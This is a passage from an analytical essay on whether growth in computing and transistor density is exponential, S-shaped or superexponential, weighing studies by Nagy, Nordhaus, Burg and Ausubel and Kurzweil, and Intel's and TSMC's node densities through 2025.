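| 5 | 12-fold | 2.7-fold to 55-fold | 0.9 to 3.5 years |
| 10 | 148-fold | 15-fold to 1,500-fold | 0.9 to 2.6 years |
| 20 | 22,000-fold | 590-fold to 820,000-fold | 1.0 to 2.2 years |

The historical halving time in this series was 1.4 years. The model allows it to average 3.5 years over the next five years without any change in the underlying process, although most people looking at a plot would say the curve had bent. Twenty years at that pace would be far outside the range the model allows. A slowdown is therefore good evidence of a change in slope only if it is very sharp or long-lasting.

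Farmer and Lafond accept that some of their technologies had structural breaks, but argue that the breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. Their results support this for technologies as a group. Their forecasts also improved when they estimated the drift from more years of history, up to 16 yearly changes, the most they could test widely. This would be surprising if drifts changed often. These results are weaker evidence about any particular technology, because a model that is right on average across 53 technologies can still be wrong about one that stops improving.

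Forecasting from production instead of dates does not seem to avoid these errors. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. A follow-up by Lafond and colleagues, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that forecasts from Wright's law and from the generalised Moore's law usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts.

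Longer records allow firmer tests. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) rejected a simple exponential for all six information-technology trends they studied, most of which went back to the nineteenth century.

### Six waves in Intel's chip density

Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, made the most direct attempt to find S-curves in transistor density. They took the densest chip that Fairchild or Intel produced each year from 1959 to 2013. They chose the densest chips to try to trace the limit of what manufacturers could do. For the early years, data exist only for the top products.

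They first reproduced Moore's law for the number of transistors per chip, which doubled every 14 months at first and every 25 months later. Chip area doubled every 8.3 years, so density grew more slowly than the transistor count, doubling every 17 months until the early 1970s and every 33 months after that. These figures are consistent, since the growth rates of density and area should add up to that of the count. In the later period, the count grew at a rate of 0.33 per year and area at 0.08, which leaves 0.25 for density, or a doubling every 33 months.

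Burg and Ausubel then compared three models of density using the corrected Akaike information criterion (AICc). AICc adds a penalty for every parameter to a measure of how badly the model fits, so a lower score is better.

| Model | Main features | AICc |
|---|---|---|
| Two exponentials | Doubling every 17 months, then every 33 | −26 |
| Two S-curves | Midpoints in 1979 and 2008 | −40 |
| Six S-curves | Midpoints from 1966 to 2008 | −46 |

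The exponential model had strongly correlated errors. Every chip since 1999 was denser than it predicted, so the model's failure was not due to progress falling behind its predictions. In the two-phase model, density takes 9.5 years to go from 10% to 90% of each S-curve's ceiling. The second curve levels off at 10 million transistors per square millimetre.

The six-phase model breaks the same history into shorter waves:

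| Midpoint of wave | Characteristic time | Ceiling, in transistors per mm² |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 6.1 years | 18 |
| 1972 | 5.5 years | 350 |
| 1980 | 7.5 years | 2,800 |
| 1991 | 5.3 years | 31,000 |
| 1999 | 4.9 years | 680,000 |
| 2008 | 9.5 years | 8–10 million |

The ceiling in the last row comes from the paper's confidence interval, because the central value printed beside it is far outside that interval and is probably a misprint. Burg and Ausubel summarise the pattern as at least tenfold growth within about six years, followed by at least three years of almost no growth. They link the waves, mostly tentatively, to inventions such as the silicon-gate transistor and deep-ultraviolet lithography.

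Finally, they reduced each wave to its midpoint and fitted one large S-curve through the six midpoints. That curve levels off after one or possibly two more waves. They call this step "a speculative leap", which seems right, since it estimates a distant ceiling from six points that came from another fit.

The evidence for the six waves is also weaker than their score suggests. Each S-curve has three parameters, so the model has 18, compared with about five for the two exponentials, and there are at most 55 yearly points to fit. AICc penalises extra parameters, but its usual form assumes independent errors, which chip data rarely have. Burg and Ausubel say they reduced the risk of overfitting by estimating midpoints and durations directly from the data, but the data still determine those numbers, so some risk remains. Their procedure for finding waves also looked for a steep stretch followed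 by at least four nearly flat years, so some of the waves' regularity may come from the search.

They used a single line of companies because it has the longest public record. But a flat stretch in that record may only mean that Intel had no new generation ready while a competitor's chips became denser. With only one chip per year, even steady progress in the laboratory would appear as flat stretches and jumps.

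The end date of the data matters most for the question of a ceiling. Intel stopped publishing transistor counts and chip sizes in 2014. Burg and Ausubel thought that unofficial estimates for later chips supported their model, but they could not confirm them. The second curve of the two-phase model reaches 91% of its ceiling in 2013, so it levels off almost where the data stop, as one would expect from the bias towards low ceilings that Modis described. Burg and Ausubel also mention a chip that exceeds this ceiling, made by the startup Cerebras, with 1.2 trillion transistors and 56 times the size of the largest graphics processor. The largest graphics processors measure about 800 square millimetres, so the Cerebras chip had more than 25 million transistors per square millimetre.

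### When S-curves add up

Burg and Ausubel could answer that a seventh wave had begun, since they thought one was due. Anyone who believes in successive S-curves can say that a new one has begun whenever growth passes a predicted ceiling.

The best-known version of the idea is Kurzweil's. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he argues that each method of computing improves exponentially until it has exhausted its potential, and that a new method then takes over. He counts integrated circuits as the fifth method, after electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors, and he thinks the combined curve steepens. Others apply the idea within the chip era. *The real cost of sequencing*, a 2016 genomics paper, describes Moore's law itself as several overlaid S-curves, one for each innovation.

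A series of S-curves can add up to an exponential. The formula for nodes also works for waves, and a tenfold rise every nine years gives a doubling time of 33 months. Burg and Ausubel's second exponential has the same doubling time, so their six waves and the exponential they reject imply the same long-run growth and differ mainly in what happens within each decade.

The long-run line stays straight, however, only if new waves keep arriving at the same interval and with the same gain. If the next tenfold rise took twelve years instead of nine, the doubling time would lengthen to 3.6 years. The new technology also has to be ready early. Modis calculates that the smoothest succession occurs when the new process is 3% complete as the old one reaches about 90%. Companies have good reason to prepare a successor before the current technology runs out, which makes long gaps less likely, but a successor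 may not exist. When clock speeds stalled, the industry found another way to use more transistors but no way to keep raising clock speeds at the old rate.

A theorem by Ge and colleagues shows that growth slows and nearly stops when the supply of new technologies ends. They multiply together a fixed number of S-curves with evenly spaced midpoints. The growth rates of the curves add, so the product at first grows exponentially at their combined rate. Each time one curve passes its midpoint and levels off, the total growth rate drops, and after the last midpoint the product is nearly flat. Lasting exponential growth therefore needs new S-curves to keep arriving.

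To predict anything, someone who expects successive S-curves has to name the next technology, when it will start to contribute and how much improvement it can give. Otherwise the theory fits every outcome, because continued growth can be explained as a new curve and a stall as a gap between curves. Kurzweil did give one date. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019, when transistor features would be only a few atoms wide, but chipmakers have kept introducing denser generations since then. For chips, a forecaster can be this specific a few years ahead, since a manufacturing technique has to work in a laboratory before a factory can use it. Beyond that, the forecast depends on technologies that nobody has yet shown to work, and six past waves are too few to tell whether the next would take nine years or fifteen.

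## Evidence that growth has sped up

A chain of S-curves steepens if each new technology arrives sooner than the last or brings a larger gain. The longest records of computing hardware, which begin in the nineteenth century, bend upward on a logarithmic plot. The growth rate may have risen gradually, in which case it might keep rising, or it may have changed once or twice at particular dates and otherwise held roughly steady.

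### Six series that start before the chip

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested the long records using data that Koh and Magee had published in 2006. The data cover three tasks, with one series for performance and one for performance per dollar for each task.

| Task | Measure of performance | Technologies, oldest first |
|---|---|---|
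| Storing information | Information per unit of volume | Punch cards, magnetic tape, magnetic disks, optical disks |
| Sending information | Kilobits per second | Single cable, coaxial cable, optical cable |
| Calculating | Millions of instructions per second | Mechanical calculators, then computers made from vacuum tubes, transistors and chips |

Five of the six series go back to the nineteenth century. Each series includes only machines that beat every earlier one, so omitting a mediocre machine doesn't change it.

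Koh and Magee had drawn a straight line through the logarithms of each series. This assumes that the growth rate is constant and that the errors are independent. Nagy and colleagues examined the errors and found that neither assumption held, so they fitted a more flexible equation:

log y(t) = (1/λ) × log(1 + λ(α + βt)) + ε(t)

Here y is performance, t is the date, α and β set the level and the pace, and ε is the error. The correlation between the errors at two dates shrinks exponentially as the dates get further apart.

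The shape of the curve depends on λ. Leaving the error aside, the growth rate equals β × y^(−λ), so λ determines how growth responds to the level that the technology has already reached. If λ is zero, the level makes no difference and the line is straight. A negative λ means that growth speeds up as performance rises, and a positive λ means that it slows down. The doubling time changes by about 0.69 × λ years for every year that passes. For a technology that starts out doubling every two years:

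| λ | Shape | Doubling time after 10 years | Doubling time after 20 years | Total growth over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | Steepening | 1.3 years | 0.6 years | 135,000-fold |
| 0 | Straight | 2.0 years | 2.0 years | 1,000-fold |
| 0.1 | Flattening | 2.7 years | 3.4 years | 190-fold |

(The model of Bloom and colleagues, with constant research effort, is the same equation with λ at 0.2.)

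In all six series, λ was negative and statistically significant, so Nagy and colleagues rejected the simple exponential and concluded that doubling times had been shrinking.

### A curve that reaches infinity

With a negative λ, the doubling time falls in a straight line until it reaches zero, when performance becomes infinite. In the example above, this happens after 29 years. Nagy and colleagues calculated this date for each series, but the margins of error were so wide that they thought the dates were useless as a guide to timing.

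The best-known curve of this kind describes human population. The essay *1960* explains it with a simplified case: if 100 million people lived in the year 1, the first doubling took 1,000 years, and each later doubling took half as long as the last, the population would be infinite by about the year 2000. The scientist Heinz von Foerster fitted a more careful version that matched the population almost perfectly from the Stone Age to his own day. His 1960 paper in *Science* was titled "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". That date has now passed, and population growth stopped following the curve decades earlier.

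Performance can't become infinite, so the fitted curve must fail at some point. This limits how far the curve can be extended, but it doesn't count against the curve's fit to past data. A plain exponential would also exceed any physical limit eventually, only later. Nagy and colleagues say that the pattern of growth will inevitably change if their equation is right. They suggest that the cost of chip factories, which was then doubling every three years, might force a change well before physical limits do.

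They also offer a possible reason for the equation. In their model, an innovation needs many separate advances and is complete only when the last one arrives. Under fairly general conditions, the date of the last arrival follows one of three standard probability distributions, which correspond to λ below, at and above zero. When λ is negative, there is a latest possible date by which every advance must have arrived. To get from dates to performance, they assume that cost depends only on the probability that the innovation has already happened, and that the costs of independent technologies add up. Cost then falls to zero at the latest possible date. There is no obvious reason why real costs should behave that way, so the model adds little to the evidence from the fits.

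### Three curves that fit about equally well

A negative λ does not prove that growth sped up gradually. If a line is straight until 1945 and then straight again at a steeper slope, a smooth curve through it will also bend upward. Nagy and colleagues tried two alternatives:

- The two-piece exponential has one constant growth rate up to a certain date and another afterwards. The data determine the date.
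- The double exponential, an idea of Kurzweil's, has a growth rate that itself grows exponentially. Its doubling time keeps shrinking but never reaches zero.

They compared the fits using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), on which lower scores are better. It works much like the AICc in Burg and Ausubel's study, but the penalty for each extra parameter is the logarithm of the number of data points. With 30 records, for example, each extra parameter adds 3.4 to the score.

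| Curve | Number of parameters | BIC compared with the λ curve |
|---|---|---|
| Two-piece exponential | 6 | Better in five series of six |
| Double exponential | 5 | Worse in four series of six |

The two-piece exponential did slightly better, but Nagy and colleagues judged the differences much too small to rank the three curves. The curves almost coincide over the period of the data and separate only when extended into the future. A second test favoured the two-piece exponential over the simple one in all six series, but it is probably a little too generous to the two-piece curve, because the break date came from the same data.

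The choice among the curves matters a great deal for forecasting. The two-piece exponential implies that growth stopped speeding up decades ago and has continued at a constant exponential rate since, while the other two imply that it was still speeding up when the data ended. Nagy and colleagues were wary of the two-piece version despite its good scores, because once a model has two trends, it is unclear what rules out a third. That objection is fair, but it also counts against any confident forecast, including theirs. Looking more closely at when the slope changed could help.

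### A break in the 1940s and another in the 1980s

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the economist William Nordhaus (2007) collected data on 253 devices, from pencil and paper to the personal computers of 2006. He defined one unit of computing power as the speed of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80 seconds. He measured early machines by how long they took to add, and later ones with standard benchmark programs.

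His test for a single break picked 1944, though neighbouring years fit nearly as well. He also ran a regression in which the slope could change in 1945 and every ten years after that. It gives the following rates for the cost of computing, after inflation:

| Period | Fall in cost, logarithmic rate per year | Time for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | over 100 years |
| 1945–1955 | 45.1% | 1.5 years |
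| 1955–1965 | 42.5% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 36.3% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 21.6% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 74.3% | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 60.8% | 1.1 years |

The pre-war data are poor. Nordhaus considered only 12 of his 32 technologies from before 1940 reasonably reliable, and estimates for the same early machine could differ by a factor of three. A different method in the same paper puts the gains before the 1940s at around 3% a year. These problems are too small to explain the jump to 45% a year, since a threefold error at one end of a ninety-year period changes the yearly rate by only 1.2 percentage points. Even the best machines before the war were 10 to 100 times as fast as a person working by hand, while the typical computer of the 1950s was more than 100,000 times as fast. In a 1946 contest in Tokyo, a Japanese abacus champion beat the American army's best operator of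 an electric calculator in four rounds out of five.

In the rows after 1945, the rate of improvement fell for three decades and then more than tripled. This does not look like a smoothly steepening curve, and Nordhaus's data don't fit a single break either. He could not explain the slow stretch in the 1960s and 1970s. Costs fell by 37% a year between 1945 and 1980 and by 64% a year after 1980. In his regression, the change of slope in 1985 is highly significant, but the apparent slowdown after 1995 is not.

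Jim Gray (1999), in *What Next?*, his lecture on receiving computer science's Turing Award, had already divided the record of performance per dollar into three periods. His doubling times can be compared with the averages that Nordhaus's rates imply for the same years:

| Period | Doubling time according to Gray | Doubling time from Nordhaus's rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1890–1960 | 7 years | 7.0 years |
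| 1955–1985 | 2.3 years | 2.1 years |
| 1985–1999 | 1 year | 1.0 year |

The two sets agree closely, but they are not independent, because both draw on earlier work by the roboticist Hans Moravec. The first row also shows how easily the choice of dates can make an abrupt change look gradual. Gray's figure of seven years suggests a moderate pace that later quickened, but in Nordhaus's data nearly all the progress of those 70 years came in the last fifteen, after machines became electronic.

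Gray associates the third period with chips that hold very large numbers of transistors. But some of the yearly doubling came from software. Elsewhere in the lecture, he credits hardware with growth of 60% a year and software with 40%. At 60% a year, hardware alone doubles about every 18 months.

The long record is probably best read as two upward steps in the growth rate with a slowdown between them. On this reading, growth still sped up over a century, but we can't use the record to predict when a third step would come.

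### Straight lines that fit well

Magee, who helped to assemble the data that Nagy and colleagues used, continued to describe technological progress as exponential. Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, studied 28 areas of technology and found that a straight line fitted the logarithm of performance well in every one. A follow-up, *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016), gives the total number of performance measures as 73 and reports that the yearly rates vary widely between areas.

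A straight line's good fit is weak evidence against a bend, though. If a technology's growth rate rises steadily and doubles over the period the data cover, a straight line still explains 99% of the variation in the logarithm of the data. Only a test that compares the line with a curve can detect the difference, and Nagy and colleagues ran such a test.

Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) cite the forecasting study by Farmer and Lafond as rigorous proof that long-term trends are random walks around an exponential. Farmer also co-wrote the study that rejected the exponential. The two studies are compatible because Farmer and Lafond did not set out to test for a bend, and they forecast at most twenty years ahead, while most of the series from Koh and Magee span more than a century. If technology trends generally steepened, forecasts that extend the past rate should turn out too low. Farmer and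 Lafond's forecasts for more than eleven years ahead were slightly too high on average. Steepening therefore does not seem to be the rule for technologies as a group, even if the trend for computers steepened between 1900 and 2000.

### Kurzweil's double exponential

Kurzweil has a theory of why growth in computing should speed up continuously. He sets it out in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*. He starts with two assumptions. The power of computers, V, is proportional to what people know about building them, W. And better computers help people learn faster, so the rate at which W grows is proportional to V:

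dW/dt = c × W

This gives an ordinary exponential. Kurzweil then adds that the resources devoted to computing also grow exponentially, at some rate r. If knowledge grows in proportion to these resources as well, the equation becomes

dW/dt = c × e^(rt) × W

The growth rate is now c × e^(rt), which itself grows exponentially. The result is a double exponential.

Kurzweil considered and rejected a curve that reaches infinity in a finite time. Knowledge follows such a curve whenever it grows in proportion to a power of W greater than one, which is the same condition as a negative λ. He found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy, and he also believed that the data matched a double exponential.

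The weak point in his derivation is the step from resources to growth, which ignores the possibility that each further improvement takes more work. Bloom and colleagues found that research effort on chips rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. If the growth rate had risen in proportion, a doubling time of two years in 1971 would have shrunk to about six weeks by 2014, but nothing like that happened. Computers do feed back into chip design, and Flamm also describes how cheaper computers made it cheaper to model and engineer the next generation of chips. But this feedback seems to have mostly offset the growing difficulty of the work.

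Kurzweil's appendix also contains a formula that he fitted to twentieth-century machines. If S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, then

log₁₀ S = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

The formula implies these doubling times:

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | about 1 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 years |
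| 2023 | 10 million billion (10¹⁶) | 0.9 years |

The last row was a forecast, and it mattered to him because he estimated that a human brain can perform 10¹⁶ calculations per second.

### How the double exponential did after 2005

Kurzweil's formula predicted that the amount of computing a dollar buys would grow about 220,000-fold from 2005 to 2023. In the introduction to *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he reports that it has grown only about 11,200-fold since 2005. That is a doubling every 16 months, the figure he now gives, and slightly slower than the 14 months his formula gave for the year 2000. By his own numbers, then, growth has not sped up since 2005.

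*Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), an essay marking twenty years since the first book, finds that price-performance in 2023 was about a factor of 100 below the forecast. Slower growth after 2005 accounts for a factor of about 20, so the best machines of 2005 were probably already below the forecast line.

Kurzweil is the best-known advocate of a double exponential, but his newer chart, which runs from 1939 to 2023, shows something close to ordinary exponential growth since the Second World War. He describes it as "a roughly straight line" on a logarithmic scale. He also says that rougher figures for earlier machines extend the trend back to at least the 1880s, which contradicts Nordhaus.

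Other checks on newer data have been informal. Muehlhauser and Rieber judged that Koh and Magee's series for instructions per dollar, extended with prices and speeds from computer-hardware websites, was still growing exponentially. They did not test whether the growth rate was changing.

The LessWrong forum post *super exponential versus exponential growth in compute price* (2023) argues that the steepening has continued. Its author added a recent graphics card to Kurzweil's old plot and drew a new curve by eye. The curve implied a doubling time of 0.93 years in 2023 and a roughly thousandfold improvement by 2030, compared with tenfold from an ordinary exponential. The author thinks the doubling times of two to three years in other recent studies are misleading, because those studies cover a single technology that is partway along its S-curve.

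That could be true, but the post's own numbers undermine its main claim. The graphics card cost $270 and performed 21.4 trillion operations per second, or about 8 × 10¹³ per $1,000. The best chip in the post's table reaches 1.3 × 10¹⁴, but on 8-bit numbers, which take much less work than the 32-bit numbers Moravec used to compare older machines. Kurzweil's formula gives 10¹⁶ for the same year, a gap of about two orders of magnitude that is easy to overlook on a plot covering more than twenty. One reader asked how well the curve would have forecast progress in the past, and Kurzweil's own curve has done badly since 2005.

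### From whole computers to transistors

All of this evidence is about whole machines, and most of the long series include technologies that contain no transistors. A switch from vacuum tubes to transistors can steepen a curve for calculations per dollar, but it does not show how quickly transistors shrink. Even when every machine contains chips, performance and transistor counts can grow at different rates. Nordhaus calculated that from 1982 to 2001 computing power grew 18 percentage points a year faster than Moore's law would imply.

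Worldwide totals are an even less direct measure of chip progress. *Halfway to the Singularity* cites a 2011 study by Hilbert and López, who estimated the world's total computing capacity. It grew 42-fold between 1986 and 1993, 81-fold in the next seven years and 130-fold in the seven after that, so the doubling time fell from 1.3 years to 1.0. But the total also rises when people buy more computers, so its growth could have sped up even if chips had improved at a constant pace.

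Another problem is that the series Nagy and colleagues used end in the early 2000s. That is around the time clock speeds stalled and a decade before chipmakers' two-year cycle ended, so the data can't show whether either event slowed growth.

### Faster nodes in the 1990s

The clearest speed-up within the chip era came in the mid-1990s, when the interval between nodes fell from about three years to two. Flamm calculates that the cost per transistor falls by 21% a year with a three-year interval and by almost 30% with a two-year one, if each node halves the area of a transistor and the cost of processing a given area of silicon stays the same. In logarithmic terms, the annual rate of decline increases by half, from 0.23 to 0.35.

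Unlike the bends in the long series, this speed-up has a documented cause. SEMATECH sponsored a faster roadmap to make American chipmakers more competitive. This was a deliberate, one-time change of schedule, and it didn't lead to the cycle being shortened further to one year.

The date of the speed-up is slightly uncertain. Industry roadmaps first put it at 1995, but those published after 2004 moved it to 1998. Flamm agrees with the economists Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel that it happened in the mid-1990s.

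Intel's history makes the speed-up look larger and earlier than it was for the industry. The company left the memory business in 1985 and turned to designing processors, and its manufacturing fell behind. Flamm compares the dates when Intel and the memory makers first used each node:

| Node | Year Intel reached it | Years behind the memory makers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 nm | 1989 | 2 |
| 800 nm | 1991 | 3 |
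| 350 nm | 1995 | 1 |
| 250 nm | 1997 | 0 |

The memory makers took nine years to get from 800 to 250 nanometres, and Intel took six. Intel was catching up, so it was already on a two-year cycle while the rest of the industry was still on a three-year one. Anyone who measures Moore's law by Intel's processors alone will therefore mistake part of this catch-up for faster progress at the frontier.

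This may explain why every Intel chip from 1999 onward in Burg and Ausubel's data was denser than their long-run exponential predicted. Intel's density seems to have jumped in the late 1990s and then gone back to growing at about its old rate, although the jump makes the slope look steeper. The long-run exponential doubled every 33 months, and the 38% cut in area per node that Intel later reported implies a doubling about every 35 months.

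The number of bits on a memory chip grew more slowly after the change, doubling every two years instead of every 18 months. Chipmakers moved to finer lines sooner, but larger chips and better cell designs no longer added a second doubling with each node.

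## Transistor density since 2010

The faster schedule that chipmakers adopted in the 1990s ended in 2014. New nodes have since arrived at irregular intervals, and their gains in density range from less than 10% to almost threefold. Calculating the growth rate requires each node's density and the date it reached volume production, and manufacturers have some freedom in how they report both.

### Why node names mislead

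Node names used to track density well. Each was about 0.7 times the last, as in 90, 65, 45 and 32 nm, matching the linear shrink needed to double density. In 2017 the Intel engineer Mark Bohr complained in *Let's clear up the node naming mess* that some companies had kept advancing the names even when density rose little or not at all.

Current node names don't match any length on the chip. WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC 5-Nanometer Update* estimates that on TSMC's 5 nm node, the centres of neighbouring transistor gates are about 48 nm apart and those of the finest wires about 30 nm apart. The names also aren't comparable between companies. WikiChip puts TSMC's 7 nm node at about 91 million transistors per square millimetre, while Intel gives 100.8 million for its 10 nm node. In 2021 Intel renamed an improved version of that process "Intel 7", although it was no denser.

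*The Node Is Nonsense* says that chipmakers are not about to run out of room, though the shrinking numbers make it look that way. By its figures, the length and width of a transistor have each shrunk about 1,000-fold since 1971, while the number of transistors on a chip has grown about 15-million-fold. Shrinking accounts for a factor of about one million, so larger chips and tighter layouts must account for the other factor of about 15.

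### Peak density and average density

Engineers build a processor's logic, the part that calculates, from small ready-made circuits called standard cells. Bohr wanted every manufacturer to report density with a formula based on two of these cells:

density = 0.6 × (transistors in a NAND cell ÷ its area) + 0.4 × (transistors in a scan flip-flop ÷ its area)

A NAND cell is a simple logic circuit with four transistors, so one that covers 0.04 square micrometres has a density of 100 million transistors per square millimetre. A scan flip-flop is a larger circuit that holds one bit. The weights reflect the mix of small and large cells in a typical design. Multiplying gate spacing by wire spacing is simpler, but Bohr points out that it misses improvements in cell design.

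The formula gives a peak density, as if the whole chip consisted of these two cells packed without gaps. Real chips are much less dense. For Intel's 22 nm node, the formula gives 15.3 million transistors per square millimetre, but a four-core processor that Intel made on that node in 2012 averaged 8.75 million (1.4 billion transistors on 160 square millimetres). An eight-core processor from 2014, on the same node, averaged 7.3 million.

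Bohr considers such averages meaningless because they depend on how much memory a designer includes and how fast the chip has to run. That is a good reason not to use them to compare two factories, but a weaker reason to ignore them when measuring how much chips have improved, since buyers get the average density and not the peak. Intel also stood to gain from the formula, which put its factories well ahead of their rivals when its next node was late.

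Memory needs a measure of its own. A standard SRAM cell uses six transistors to store one bit, and manufacturers report its area in square micrometres. TSMC also publishes a figure that it calls chip density. It describes an imaginary chip made of 50% logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analogue circuits, as a footnote in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils 1.4nm technology* explains. If these shares refer to area, and the densities of the three parts rise by factors L, S and A, then

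gain in chip density = 1 / (0.5/L + 0.3/S + 0.2/A)

Doubling the density of the logic alone would therefore make this chip only 1.33 times as dense.

| Figure | What it describes | Peak or average |
|---|---|---|
| Bohr's formula | Two types of logic cell | Peak |
| SRAM cell area | One memory cell | Peak |
| SRAM array density | A block of memory with its control circuits | Average over the block |
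| TSMC's chip density | A fixed mix of circuits | Average over an imaginary chip |
| Transistors divided by die area | A product on sale | Average over a real chip |

Some engineers have proposed replacing node names with three separate densities, for logic transistors, main-memory cells and the connections between processor and memory. IEEE Spectrum's *Experts Invent a New Way to Track Semiconductor Technology* gives the leading values at the time as 38 million, 383 million and 12,000 per square millimetre. The logic figure is less than half of WikiChip's peak estimate for TSMC's 7 nm node. Because definitions can differ this much, calculating a growth rate requires figures that all use the same definition.

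### Intel's delays

By Bohr's formula, Intel's densities and the doubling times between them are:

| Node | Volume production | Million transistors per mm² | Gain | Doubling time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 nm | 2010 | 7.5 | – | – |
| 22 nm | 2012 | 15.3 | 2.0-fold | 1.9 years |
| 14 nm | 2014 | 37.5 | 2.5-fold | 1.5 years |
| 10 nm | 2019 | 100.8 | 2.7-fold | 3.5 years |
| 18A | 2025 | 238 | 2.4-fold | 4.8 years |

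Intel published the figures for 22, 14 and 10 nm, which Electronics Maker reported in 2017. Those for 32 nm and 18A are estimates from outside Intel. All five are peak values for logic.

Starting in 2007, Intel released processors on a schedule it called "tick-tock". One year it moved an existing design to a new node, and the next year it introduced a new design on the same node. The schedule depended on a new node every two years, and the 14 nm node of 2014 was the last to arrive roughly on time. Intel acknowledged in its annual report for 2016 that tick-tock was over.

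In March 2017 Intel was still promising 10 nm chips that year, with about twice the density of its rivals' 10 nm nodes, according to Merritt (2017), in *Intel Unveils 10, 22nm Processes*. The company admitted that "the time between nodes has lengthened", as TOP500's *Intel Holds Pep Rally for Moore's Law* reported. Intel argued that each node now more than doubled density, which made up for the longer wait. It also said the law was "not ending at any time we can see ahead of us", according to eeNews Europe's *Intel on Moore's Law setting the record straight*.

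The defence would hold if Intel had kept to its planned dates. Density would have risen from 15.3 million transistors per square millimetre in 2012 to 100.8 million in 2017, doubling every 1.8 years. But Intel shipped only a few 10 nm processors in 2018 and did not reach volume production until 2019, which stretched the doubling time to 2.6 years. The 2.7-fold jump in density from 14 nm to 10 nm probably contributed to the delay, because a larger jump requires more new techniques to work at once. The next node was also late. In 2017 Intel expected its 7 nm chips between 2020 and 2022, but they arrived in 2023 under the name Intel 4.

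### Slow growth on a punctual schedule

According to the table, Intel was ahead of the two-year pace until 2014. Averages over its products give a different picture. Flamm took his figure of 38% less area per transistor at each node from a chart that Intel showed investors in 2015:

| Node | First product | Area per transistor (130 nm = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 130 nm | 2002 | 1.00 |
| 90 nm | 2004 | 0.62 |
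| 65 nm | 2006 | 0.38 |
| 45 nm | 2008 | 0.24 |
| 32 nm | 2010 | 0.15 |
| 22 nm | 2012 | 0.09 |
| 14 nm | 2014 | 0.04 |

From 130 to 22 nm, each step multiplied density by 1.61. At two years per node, that is a doubling every 2.9 years. Density grew about 11-fold over the five steps, which took ten years, compared with 32-fold if it had doubled at every node. Intel delivered all five nodes on time, so density was already doubling much more slowly than every two years before any delays.

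Flamm finds it "puzzling" that the reduction was exactly the same at five nodes in a row. He suspects that Intel drew a long-run trend instead of averaging real manufacturing data. If so, the chart is decent evidence for the rate over the decade but very poor evidence about any single node. The 14 nm node does differ from the trend. Area per transistor fell by about 52%, which made average density 2.1 times as high. Even this improvement, Intel's best, was smaller than the 2.5 times that Bohr's formula gives for peak density.

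The average density of Intel's chips normally doubled every three years even before the later slowdowns, so a three-year doubling time is a sharp deceleration only when compared with the popular two-year figure.

### TSMC since 2015

TSMC took over the lead in density while Intel was stuck at 14 nm. The company rarely publishes densities in transistors per square millimetre. It states how much denser the logic on a new node is than on an older one, and multiplying these gains together gives a record in the company's own figures:

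| Node | Volume production | Gain in logic density over the previous row | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| N16 (16 nm) | 2015 | – | – |
| N7 (7 nm) | 2018 | 3-fold | 1.9 years |
| N5 (5 nm) | First half of 2020 | 1.84-fold | 2.3 years |
| N3E (3 nm) | Second half of 2023 | 1.6-fold | 5.2 years |
| N2 (2 nm) | Fourth quarter of 2025 | 1.2-fold | 8.1 years |

The density gains for N7 and N2 come from TSMC's description of its current technologies, which gives the 1.2-fold gain for N2P, a faster version of N2 with the same design rules. The gain for N5 comes from TSMC's *Logic*, a list of the company's research papers, and the gain for N3E comes from AnandTech's *TSMC Details 3nm Evolution*.

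TSMC's logic density grew 5.5-fold from 2015 to 2020, doubling every two years. Growth then slowed to a doubling every six years, so density did not quite double over the next five and a half years.

The exact numbers are uncertain. TSMC released a denser version of its 3 nm node, N3, in late 2022, with 1.7 times the logic density of N5. Measured to N3, the doubling time after 2020 was about 3.5 years, and growth from N3 to N2 looks even slower than in the table. Using N3 only changes how the slowdown is divided between the two steps. N3 was also expensive to make, and AnandTech expected most customers to choose N3E. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Kicks Off 3nm Production* reports a 1.7-fold gain for N3E and 1.6-fold for N3, the reverse of AnandTech's figures. AnandTech's version is more plausible because N3E has looser design rules. If N3E's gain were 1.7-fold, TSMC's doubling time since 2020 would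 be 5.5 years instead of 6.

TSMC also seems unlikely to have slowed only because it fell behind its competitors, as Intel had. SemiWiki compared the 2 nm generation of the three leading manufacturers and put TSMC well ahead in logic cell density, with Intel second and Samsung third, so the frontier itself has slowed.

Density growth may have slowed partly because TSMC's customers wanted other improvements more. N2P uses 36% less power than N3E at the same speed, and a designer whose chip is already hard to cool may value that more than extra transistors. Density growth has therefore slowed more than growth in the usefulness of new nodes.

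Whole-chip density has grown more slowly than logic density. According to a 2024 paper included in TSMC's *Logic*, N2 has just over 1.15 times the chip density of the 3 nm node. From N5 to N3E, the formula for mixed chips gives a 1.23-fold gain if only the logic became denser. Together, these steps give a gain of about 1.4-fold between 2020 and late 2025, a doubling time of roughly 11 years. The true gain is probably somewhat larger, since analogue circuits may have shrunk a little too.

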